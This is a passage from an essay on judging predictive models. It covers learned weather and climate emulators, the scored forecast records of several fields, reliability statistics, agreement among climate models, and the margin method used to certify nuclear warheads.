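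Neither the 162,751 heat records nor the learned ensembles' success on such records is therefore a clear test of extrapolation. Whether a forecast extrapolates depends on whether the same processes have operated at similar strength anywhere in the training data. The value of a single variable can mislead. Dubai's rain was far outside the local range, but the models could forecast it. FourCastNet failed on very low pressure that was well inside the global range because it occurred in an unfamiliar kind of storm. A tropical cyclone stronger than any since 1979 would have no counterpart even in another ocean, and a warming climate makes such storms more likely.

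### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly effect

A learned model may also forecast well for reasons that would not carry over to a different climate. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows very quickly at small scales and then spreads to larger ones. Physics-based models reproduce this butterfly effect, but Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that accurate learned models do not. They also trained a network to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. Physics-based equations break down when run backwards, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past and any small error grows uncontrollably. The network stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast network.

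Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to detail missing from the training data. They tested this on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. Its version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its version with 1-hour steps did so for only 2 days, though the latter's errors grew more like those of a physics-based model. The 1-hour version may do worse partly because it takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error.

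The suggested explanation is that learned models learn the usual effect of small, fast processes on large-scale weather without simulating those processes. This helps with next week's forecast, but the models' skill would then depend on that effect staying the same, much as the old Phillips curve depended on stable expectations of inflation.

### Climates that nobody has observed

Climate projection tests this dependence. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated the 2017 storm that led to the emergency at Oroville Dam in California as it might occur in a warmer climate. Two of the AI weather models lost almost all the effect of the added warmth within 24 hours.

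Researchers have since built *climate emulators*. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, use the term for learned models that imitate physics-based climate models, or learn from past observations, using much less computing power. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight learned climate models from six groups. The groups trained their models only on data for 1979 to 2014, then gave the models the observed sea temperatures and had them simulate the atmosphere up to 2024. The learned models reproduced the climate of this period about as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some of them underestimated the warming.

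Next, the groups raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 degrees and then by 4, and the models' predictions diverged. The 11 climate models that Kiehl examined had also produced similar results for the past but different estimates of how much warming carbon dioxide causes. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reasonably concludes that simulating recent decades well is a necessary but not sufficient test of a climate model. It adds that most of these models are trained to keep errors small over a few days, which does not guarantee a correct response to warming.

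The groups had to leave carbon dioxide out of the inputs. Its concentration has risen so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and learn *when* each major El Niño happened instead of what causes its effects. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that versions of the emulator ACE2 that received carbon dioxide as an input seemed to rely on its steady rise more than on sea temperature. This reliance works well for the past, when both rose together, but it would fail in a simulation where the sea warms while carbon dioxide stays constant. A physics-based model still produces warmer air in that case. Hiding some input variables during training, combined with removing global averages from the data, made the emulator more accurate outside its training data.

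Nobody has observed a world with seas 4 degrees warmer, so evaluators have to compare the emulators with physics-based climate models. Agreement with those models is useful evidence, but an emulator that disagreed with them could in principle be right. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose using real data instead, by training a model on the cooler season and testing it on the warmer one. To find out whether this test is informative about climate change, they trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall in each of four regions, once across seasons and once on data from 1979 to 1988 with a test on 2019 to 2025. In three of the four regions, the designs that did better across seasons also tended to do better in the later climate.

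Emulators that combine learned parts with a physics-based model became much less accurate in the seasonal test. Splitting the task into physically meaningful parts helped considerably, but made the emulators modestly less accurate under familiar conditions. Beucler's networks with built-in conservation laws had shown a similar trade-off in a simulated warmer world. The seasonal test requires few resources and uses real weather, but it cannot detect every shortcut. The winters and summers come from the same years, so a network that inferred the date from carbon dioxide levels could still pass.

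## What the records of different fields show

Nobody can yet score a prediction about seas 4 degrees warmer, but people have scored other kinds of predictions for decades. Some of the records are excellent and others are hardly better than guessing. The models behind them differ greatly in how much theory they contain, so comparing the records is a rough test of what lasting success depends on. For each record, it matters who scored the predictions and which baseline they used.

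### Weather

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that physics-based forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth) found a gain of about the same size in the northern hemisphere over the 1990s. Both results describe large-scale pressure patterns, but forecasts of conditions near the ground have improved too. Haiden and colleagues report that the share of ECMWF's temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years.

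ECMWF scores its own forecasts, but the world's main forecasting centres also exchange scores under standards agreed through the World Meteorological Organization, including scores based on weather balloon readings. ECMWF also compares its forecasts with those from ERA5, which uses a fixed, older version of its model and is a stricter baseline than persistence. If both versions do better in the same year, the weather was probably easier to predict. In 2025, for example, ECMWF's average error in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead fell to its lowest level yet, just under 150 km. The current model's lead over the older version had hardly changed for several years, so Haiden and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to storms that were easier to predict.

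Bauer and colleagues consider the daily, worldwide scoring of forecasts an advantage that many other sciences lack. Their example is a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that put the weather systems over Europe in the wrong place. Forecasters traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical east Pacific, where few instruments measure the wind. When they reran the forecast and kept the simulated conditions in that region close to what had actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. Forecasting centres still needed satellites and faster computers to use such findings. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere did not become as accurate as those for the northern until around 1999, when forecasters found better ways to use satellite data.

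### Global temperature

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 of the early ones with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little.

A projection can fail because the model is wrong about the climate or because its users guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in *forcing*, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. They then scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts:

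implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

If the temperature rises by 0.5 degrees while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, is 1.85 degrees. A model that gets the ratio of warming to forcing right can still project the wrong temperature if people emit more or less than its users assumed.

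The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated the later warming by about 54%. But the forcing in that scenario also rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen had expected more methane and more halocarbons, a group of gases that includes ozone-depleting refrigerants. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

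With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened, but the improvement is smaller than it sounds. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score against a baseline of no warming, and the average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The score uses plain errors rather than squared ones, so 0.69 means missing the observed trend by about 31%. More projections may count as consistent partly because the forcing is uncertain, which makes the test easier to pass.

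Some projections had been right only because their errors cancelled, so the average did not rise. A projection that Murray Mitchell published in 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on the implied warming. Like several models of its time, it assumed that the air warms at once, although the oceans delay the warming, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The first mistake made the projected warming too large and the second made it too small, much as two wrong values had cancelled in the groundwater model. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, cited the study as a reason to think that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The results corrected for forcing support that explanation much better for Hansen's model than for Mitchell's.

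The theory in the early models was simple but secure. Most balanced the energy the Earth gains against the energy it loses, and took the strength of the response from a more detailed model. The record is small. It covers one quantity, and three of the 17 projections are scenarios from Hansen's single model of 1988. One of the four scorers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built that model, though the four published their data and code. "No warming" was a reasonable baseline in 1970, when many people thought the world was cooling, but by the 1990s it was easy to beat. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* extends the temperatures only to 2020, so the comparison omits the unusually hot years from 2023 to 2025, which averaged more than 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial levels.

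### Epidemics

In April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts every week, and the organisers archived them before anyone knew the outcome. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths in the 50 states over 79 weeks. Many of the scorers had also submitted forecasts, but no one could revise a forecast once it was archived.

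The baseline forecast assumed that next week's deaths would equal last week's. A forecast's error score rises if its range is too wide or misses the outcome. An ensemble that combined all the eligible forecasts had 39% less error than the baseline. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline, and the worst had more than three times its error. Two individual models came close to the ensemble, with 36% and 37% less error than the baseline, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which two would do so. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

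Forecasts got worse as they reached further ahead, but their advantage over the baseline did not shrink:

| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Average error of the best model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Improvement on the baseline | 30% | 43% |

The best model's error rose by 60%, but its skill also went up because the baseline, which assumes no change, is a much worse guess for next month than for next week. A hospital manager deciding how many spare beds to keep therefore needs to know the error as well as the skill.

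These results are for deaths, which are easier to forecast than infections because they follow infections by several weeks. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, forecasts of cases more than one week ahead had proved so unreliable by September 2021 that the organisers dropped them from the main ensemble. The death forecasts were least accurate when people most needed them. They were generally too low while a wave was rising and too high while it was falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

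Using theory made no obvious difference to accuracy. Some of the best models simulated how the virus spreads, and others mostly extended recent trends. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues also warn that an alarming forecast may lead people to stay at home, which could make the forecast wrong.

An earlier attempt to track disease with almost no theory started well. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated current flu activity from people's searches, a week or two before the CDC could publish figures from doctors' reports. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the CDC had compared 50 million search terms with past flu data and kept the 45 that matched best. On data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

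Then, when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, Google's flu estimates were too low. Google revised the model, but David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were about double the CDC's figures. A simple projection from the CDC's weeks-old reports was more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

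Lazer and colleagues thought some of the chosen terms reflected winter rather than flu, and that Google's frequent changes to its search engine had altered what people typed. News reports about flu may also have led healthy people to search for symptoms. The correlation of 0.97 was weak evidence against these problems. A model that always gives twice the true figure has a correlation of 1 with it, and anything that rises every winter will correlate fairly well with flu. The searches did contain some information, because combining them with the old CDC reports gave better estimates than either source alone.

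### Recessions and inflation

Economic forecasters have long records but predict turning points poorly. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It found 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell. In April of the year before, the average private-sector forecast had predicted only 5 of them, and the International Monetary Fund, which published the study, had predicted 6. By October of the recession year, private forecasters were still missing 35.

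Someone who always predicted "no recession" would have been right 88.3% of the time, since 1,153 of the 1,306 yearly results in the sample had no recession. The private forecasts made in April of the year before were right slightly less often, 88.1% of the time, because they also included eight false alarms.

Part of this failure comes from asking for a single number, as with GraphCast and record heat. A good forecaster can see an increased risk of recession and still expect growth on average. But if forecasters had seen the risk, they should have predicted lower growth than usual before recessions. Their forecasts were almost exactly the same as usual in the early months of the year before a recession, and began to fall only around the middle of that year. The IMF and private forecasters made nearly identical predictions throughout, so their agreement wasn't evidence that either was right.

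Central banks do better over short periods. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's forecasts for 2015 to 2025 with several alternatives, including an autoregressive model, which predicts a quantity only from its own past values and contains no economics. The figures below show that model's typical error divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank did better.

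| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Growth in output | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Growth in wages | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's models, data and expert judgement gave it no clear advantage in forecasting inflation, output or wages two and three years ahead. Its one-year unemployment forecasts were less accurate than the simple formula's, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic scheme for paying furloughed workers.

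The Bank's central model, COMPASS, contains a great deal of theory and represents the decisions of households and firms, roughly as Lucas recommended. When the staff ran it without adding any judgement, its inflation errors two and three years ahead were about 10% smaller than those of the Bank's own forecasts. However, they used a recent version. The Bank had improved its treatment of energy prices after the experience of the preceding years, so some of the model's success on those years is accommodation rather than prediction.

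The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank's staff estimate that energy prices explain about half of that error and other global factors most of the rest. That may excuse the error at the peak, but the Bank kept underestimating inflation as it stayed high. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue that it reacted too slowly, because several errors in a row in the same direction were a sign that the trend had changed. By updating a model as soon as such errors appeared, they forecast inflation in 2021–24 substantially better than the Bank had. But they knew about the episode when they designed the test, so their method still needs to be tested on the next one.

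### Protein structure

Biologists score predictions more strictly. Every two years, the organisers of CASP, a community experiment, ask research groups to predict molecular structures that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2024, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026).

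The assessors score each predicted protein backbone from 0 to 100. In 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, the median of the best scores for single proteins rose above 90. The median has hardly risen since, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is because most predictions already match the experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Some predictions have helped laboratories correct small mistakes in their measured structures. In 2024, the groups did not miss the overall fold of any protein.

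Success was much patchier on other targets, although most groups used AlphaFold 2 or its successors:

- **RNA.** Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known, and the best learned models were no better than traditional methods.
- **Complexes of several molecules.** More than 30% of the targets were very hard, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, each group was right on only about a quarter of these.
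- **Molecules with more than one shape.** Predictions of the alternative shapes were usually much less accurate than predictions for molecules with a single shape.
- **Altered proteins.** An assessor's slides from CASP note that the methods are not sensitive to mutations, so they may give nearly the same shape for a damaged protein as for a healthy one.

AlphaFold contains little physics. It relies on a library of known structures and on comparisons between related proteins, in which parts that touch tend to have changed together during evolution. An antibody and its target have no such shared history. For RNA, Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that there are far fewer structures to train on. On both kinds of problem, the most successful groups combined learned models with older physics-based methods, though it is unclear how much the physics contributed.

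### Which conditions go with success

| Prediction | Who scored it | Baseline | Result | Theory in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3–10 days | Forecasting centres, daily | Persistence, or an older model | One day gained per decade | Known laws and fitted formulas |
| Global temperature, decades | Climate scientists, afterwards | No warming | Average skill of 0.69 | Energy balance and an estimated response |
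| COVID-19 deaths, 1–4 weeks | Hub organisers and forecasters | Last week's deaths | Ensemble had 39% less error | Varied from some to almost none |
| Current flu, from searches | Outside researchers | Old CDC reports | Worse than the baseline | Almost none |
| UK inflation, 2–3 years | The Bank's own staff | Past inflation only | About equal | Economic theory and judgement |
| Shapes of single proteins | Independent assessors, blind | Other methods and experiments | Median above 90 out of 100 | Very little physics |

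Theory alone does not explain the pattern. AlphaFold succeeded with little theory, while the Bank of England's forecasts two and three years ahead used a lot of it and gained hardly anything. Four other conditions might explain lasting success: many scored forecasts, a system that stays the same, physical limits on what can happen, and people who do not react to the forecast. Six rows are far too few to separate the effects of four conditions, particularly as weather and proteins have several at once. Comparisons within a field are more informative because the scorers and methods are similar.

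**Many scored forecasts** clearly helped in meteorology, but they are not enough. Google Flu Trends ran too high for two years, even though anyone could see the error by comparing it with the CDC's figures every week. In economics, the number of forecasts overstates how much practice forecasters had at predicting recessions, which they kept missing. The 63 countries averaged between two and three recessions each, so forecasters in any one country had very few to learn from. The temperature projections did fairly well with no earlier record of scored projections to learn from.

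**A stable system** is the best-supported explanation. The Bank's inflation forecasts were good while inflation was steady and became six times less accurate when it was not. Google Flu Trends failed after both the disease and the search engine had changed. But stability is not sufficient either, since models predict RNA less well than proteins even though the physics of both is equally stable. The difference seems to be how many similar cases the model was trained on. People also have to be able to recognise stability in advance. If the only reason to call a system stable is that forecasts of it have succeeded, the explanation is circular. There is independent evidence that the laws of motion and the chemistry of proteins are stable, whereas British inflation looked stable in 2019 mainly because it had been stable until then.

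**Physical limits** seem to matter most where there are few earlier cases to learn from. Conservation of energy closely ties the Earth's average temperature to the energy it gains and loses, which helps to explain why a few equations from the 1970s predicted warming so well. No similar law limits next year's economic output or the number of people who search online for "fever". Where there are many earlier cases, as with single proteins, a model can predict well with little physics built in.

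**People's reactions** to forecasts could explain the poor results in economics, as the Lucas critique suggests, but the recession record gives this explanation limited support. If governments had often prevented recessions that were forecast, there would be many false alarms, but there were only 8 in 1,153 years without a recession. Forecasters mostly failed to predict the recessions that did happen, so reactions to their warnings can explain few of those errors. Reactions may matter more for inflation, because the Bank's task is to bring it back to 2%. As long as the Bank succeeds, a forecast of about 2% a few years ahead should be accurate whichever model is used, or even without one. Climate scientists allow for reactions by making their projections depend on what people emit.

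The epidemic record suggests a further condition for successful forecasting, that part of the outcome has already happened. Most people who will die of an infection in the next two weeks already have it, so forecasters can use case counts to predict deaths. They have no equally good early sign for predicting cases. Weather forecasters do have an early sign, because they can observe waves that take days to cross an ocean.

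### Records that nobody cites

These comparisons also depend on which records people keep and discuss. Suppose models predict well in 20 fields and badly in 80. If writers mention 90% of the successful fields and 10% of the others, their examples will include 18 successes and 8 failures. Readers would conclude that models usually work, although they fail in four fields out of five. Any feature common to the 18 successes would also look like a cause of success, even if most of the 72 unmentioned failures shared it.

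Companies that quietly drop an inaccurate forecasting tool seldom publish its scores, so such failures are often missing from the record. A famous failure such as Google Flu Trends can bias the record the other way, because it gets more attention than a dull success, but that model was already famous when it failed.

Selection also occurs within a single record. The 28 models in the COVID-19 study were those that had submitted enough forecasts to qualify, so teams that gave up early are missing. CASP can only use molecules whose structure a laboratory has measured, so it contains few of the proteins that have no fixed shape. An and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting every recession in their 63 countries, whether or not anyone had forecast it. Registering forecasts in advance, as CASP and the Hub do, also helps because it preserves the failures of everyone who took part.

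## How to judge a model whose predictions cannot be checked in time

Registering a forecast in advance helps only if somebody can later compare it with the outcome, and some decisions have to be made before anyone can do this. A reactor's safety system should fail so rarely that engineers are unlikely to see a failure in testing. Climate projections for 2090 cannot be compared with observations until then, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992. People who rely on models in these cases need other evidence, and they need to know what assumptions that evidence depends on.

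### How little a record without failures proves

Suppose engineers use a simulation to decide whether a reactor can safely keep running, and they require it to be dangerously wrong no more than once in a million uses. It has passed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would make this chance only 5%:

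(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that a drug may cause a side effect even if nobody in a trial suffered it. If none of 300 patients had it, up to 1% of patients might still get it.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the reactor simulation could therefore still be wrong 3 times in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 8,200 years at one a day. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a far stricter requirement, that aircraft software have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the software just met that requirement, 10,000 copies running day and night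 would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

Faster computers have made it more practical to run very long software tests on simulated inputs. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that checks the outputs is correct. If there is a 1% chance that this program cannot recognise a certain dangerous output, 3 million passed tests do not reduce that doubt.

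The trials may not be independent either. If 3 million trials only replay the same 1,000 situations, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a few early failures followed by a long run of successes can sometimes give more confidence than a perfect record, because the failures show that the trials do not all have to turn out the same way.

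Ladkin (2005) reports that Littlewood and Strigini also noticed that testing can make people confident that software fails less than once in a million hours only if they were already confident before the tests began. Suppose a program is either good, failing once in 10 million hours, or poor, failing once in 100,000. A poor program has a 90% chance of running for 10,000 hours without a failure. A tester who starts out 50% sure that the program is good will be only 52.5% sure after those 10,000 hours, more than a year, of flawless running, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

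### Substitutes for a direct test

Climate scientists can test a model on past climates very unlike today's. *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (Lloyd 2010) mentions two periods they often use, the warm period about 6,000 years ago and the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Success on these tests is evidence that a model works outside the range of recent conditions, and the ice-age test exposed the fault in CESM2. But there are no thermometer readings from the ice age, so scientists have to infer its temperatures from ice cores and other indirect evidence. A model might also simulate an ice age well because it handles ice sheets well, and that is little evidence that it can simulate clouds over a hotter ocean.

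Scientists can also test a model's components. The US Department of Energy set up heavily instrumented sites on land and at sea to measure water vapour, clouds and radiation, and Lloyd reports that these and satellite data confirmed that the models' water vapour was in the right range. She considers such evidence especially strong, but small errors in the components can combine into a large error in the result. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees if nothing else changed, but the warming adds water vapour and alters clouds and ice, which usually amplifies it:

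warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

where f is the combined strength of these feedbacks. If component tests show that f lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the warming could be anything from 2.4 to 4 degrees.

A third approach tests a forecasting method by treating one model as reality. Suppose scientists have 30 climate models and a method for combining them into a forecast. They treat one model's simulation of the years up to 2025 as the observed record, apply the method to the other 29, and compare the forecast with what the chosen model does in 2090. They repeat this for each model. If the method's 90% ranges contain the "real" outcome about 27 times out of 30, the method works for worlds that resemble the models. The test can't show that the actual world resembles them, so if all 30 models leave out the same process, the method can pass and still give wrong forecasts for the actual world. The test is also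 too easy if the other 29 include a near-copy of the chosen model.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues ran a related trial on a smaller scale, using a ten-year simulation in place of reality. They trained 336 networks to imitate the simulation's small-scale processes in one season and tested them on the other seasons. The networks' errors generally grew as conditions differed more from those in training. For radiation at the ground, a physical formula with only 38 adjustable numbers lost much less accuracy than the standard networks, though it was the least accurate in the season used to fit it.

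### Using the present to narrow the future

*Emergent constraints* make use of disagreements between models. Parker's *Climate Science* (2024) describes how scientists look for a measurable feature of today's climate that depends on the same physical processes as the future change they want to predict. They then exclude or give less weight to models that get this feature wrong. Several studies have used the difference between summer and winter temperatures in this way to estimate climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

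Suppose that models with a seasonal difference of 10 degrees in some region have a sensitivity of about 2 degrees, those with 12 degrees have about 3, and those with 14 have about 4. The models' sensitivities typically differ from this line by 0.5 degrees. If the measured seasonal difference is 12 degrees, with an error of 0.5, we can estimate the sensitivity before the warming happens as 3 degrees, give or take about 0.6.

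The estimate depends on the real climate following the same relation between the present-day feature and future change as the models do. That relation may be a coincidence, since scientists who compare future change with a great many present-day features will find some correlations by chance. Even a genuine relation among the models may come from a simplification they share. A physical explanation of the relation is therefore worth more than a tighter fit, particularly if scientists can test the explanation separately.

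### Whether agreement among models adds support

Lloyd thinks that agreement among models can itself be evidence. Her example is a set of 14 climate models that reproduced twentieth-century warming in 58 simulations. The models differ in many assumptions, but in all of them greenhouse gases affect the Earth's energy budget in the same lawlike way. Following the philosopher Michael Weisberg, she argues that if sufficiently varied models with this common core all fit the observations, their variety supports the claim that greenhouse gases cause the warming. She accepts that models may agree because modellers share habits, and says her conclusion depends on how well each model fits the data.

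In 2011 Parker argued that a result on which models agree deserves high confidence only if the models are reliable enough on the question at hand, which is often hard to show. Agreement alone cannot show that they are reliable, because models that share an assumption can all be wrong if it is false.

Suppose ten models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a region will get drier, and all say yes. The two answers were equally likely at the start, and each model is right 90% of the time. If the models err independently, their agreement makes yes almost certain. But if there is also a 10% chance that a shared flaw decides the answer for all ten, in which case they are as likely to be wrong as right, the probability of yes falls to about 88%.

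| Probability that "yes" is correct | One model says yes | Ten models say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 86% | 88% |

If the models might share a flaw, agreement from nine more of them raises confidence in the prediction by two percentage points. A study that ruled out the flaw would raise it far more than another ninety models would.

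Averaging models also helps less when they share errors. If ten models each have a typical error of 1 degree and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.32 degrees. If half of the variance of the errors is common to all ten, the average has a typical error of 0.74 degrees, which is no better than the average of two independent models. Climate scientists have used models' errors in simulating the past to estimate that the few dozen models in use may be worth only about a dozen independent ones.

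Engineers have the same problem when they run several separately written programs and use the majority answer. Suppose three programs each fail once in 10,000 uses. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about 3 times in 100 million uses. If 1% of each program's failures come from a mistake that all three teams made, the system will fail about once in a million uses, over 30 times as often. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could show that the programs fail independently enough.

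Corey Dethier defends trust in agreement between models by arguing that, for yes-or-no questions, people can assume that climate models do better than chance unless there is evidence against it. They rest on accepted physics, and scientists would probably have noticed if the models were usually wrong. This assumption is reasonable, but agreement can add almost nothing even when each model does much better than chance, as in the calculation, where each is right 86% of the time despite the shared flaw.

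Parker has since described a better way to use agreement between models, which is to check how often they agree across many questions of the same kind. Highly reliable models will nearly always agree, while models that are right only slightly more often than chance will often disagree. Very unreliable models would also agree, but on the wrong answers, so scientists need other grounds for ruling out that the models are this unreliable. The method requires the equivalent of at least half a dozen independent models. Parker notes that climate models currently tend to agree strongly on questions that scientists could already answer with confidence.

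Lloyd and Parker are partly concerned with different conclusions. Physics, measurements and many kinds of model support the conclusion that greenhouse gases warm the planet, so a flaw shared by the models is unlikely to overturn it. Predictions of how much rain will fall on one region in 2090 have much less support from outside the models, so a shared flaw could easily lead the models to agree on a wrong answer.

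### Temperatures at the end of the century

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had to turn such agreement and disagreement into numbers. It usually weights every model equally, fits a bell curve to the models' projections, and takes the range that contains the middle 90% of the curve. It calls this range only "likely", meaning there is at least a 66% probability that the actual value will fall within it. In its 2013 report, for example, it judged that under fairly high emissions the world would likely be 1.4 to 3.1°C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1986–2005.

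The IPCC lowered its confidence from 90% to 66% to allow for errors that the models may share. This is sensible, but the IPCC did not calculate how large the reduction should be, and Parker asks why it was not larger.

The next generation of models raised doubts about the method. Many of them projected much more warming than expected, with climate sensitivities above 4.5 degrees, just as a major review of the evidence reaffirmed that such values were unlikely. Yet these "hot models" did well on the usual tests against past climate. Researchers then compared simulated and observed warming for 1981–2017, when greenhouse gases were rising but other influences changed little. Many of the hot models did poorly on this more specific test.

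For its 2021 report, the IPCC therefore stopped weighting all models equally when projecting global temperature. It combined results from a simpler model, whose settings agreed with observations, with three studies that gave the hot models less weight. It judged the resulting ranges "very likely", or at least 90% probable. The last two decades of the century would be 0.2 to 1.0 degrees warmer than 1995–2014 with very low emissions and 2.4 to 4.8 degrees warmer with very high ones.

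Scientists had doubted the hot models partly because they projected more warming than earlier models. If the earlier models shared a flaw, scientists could have dismissed a correct warning. Testing models against observed warming gives a better reason for doubt, since the test does not rely on older models and could also count against a model that warmed too slowly. Relying on this test still means assuming that the climate will respond to future emissions much as it has since 1981. The successful projections published since 1970 give that assumption some support, but only for smaller amounts of warming.

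The two ranges are good enough for some decisions. They do not overlap, so a government can conclude that emissions will make a large difference, even though the upper range spans a factor of two. A town planning its drains needs local detail that global models, with grid points perhaps 100 km apart, cannot supply. Wilco Hazeleger and colleagues have proposed using a detailed weather model to rerun a storm that people remember, with the warmer seas of a future climate. This could show the town how much worse the flood might be, but not how often to expect one.

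### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and then stopped. The directors of its three weapons laboratories must still assess the warheads every year and say whether testing needs to resume. Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, and by 2006 the agency in charge had endorsed it as its main method for certifying warheads, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

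The laboratories divide an explosion into stages and ask whether each will work well enough for the next. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009) illustrates this with the first explosion in a warhead, the primary, which must release enough energy to set off a larger one. The margin M is the lowest energy that designers expect from the primary minus the minimum needed. The uncertainty U is how far the primary's energy might fall below that lowest expected value, plus how far the true minimum might be above what designers think it is.

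Suppose the lowest expected energy is 10 units and the minimum needed is 7, so the margin is 3. If the primary's energy might fall 1.2 units below the expected 10 and the estimated minimum might be 0.8 too low, the uncertainty is 2 and M/U is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the primary should work even if both estimates are off by the full amount. If ageing reduces the primary's energy by 1 unit, the ratio falls to 1, and the margin just equals the uncertainty. Tracking the ratio over time can help the laboratories decide when to replace a part.

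The ratio means little without a common definition of U, which the laboratories did not have in 2009. If the 1.2 and 0.8 are each one standard deviation of independent errors that follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.5 implies a failure probability of about 2%. If they are each two standard deviations, the probability is about 1 in 60,000. Large errors may also be more common than a bell curve implies. The laboratories treated their figures as limits on the possible error, but acknowledged that the limits were uncertain and wanted ratios well above 1.

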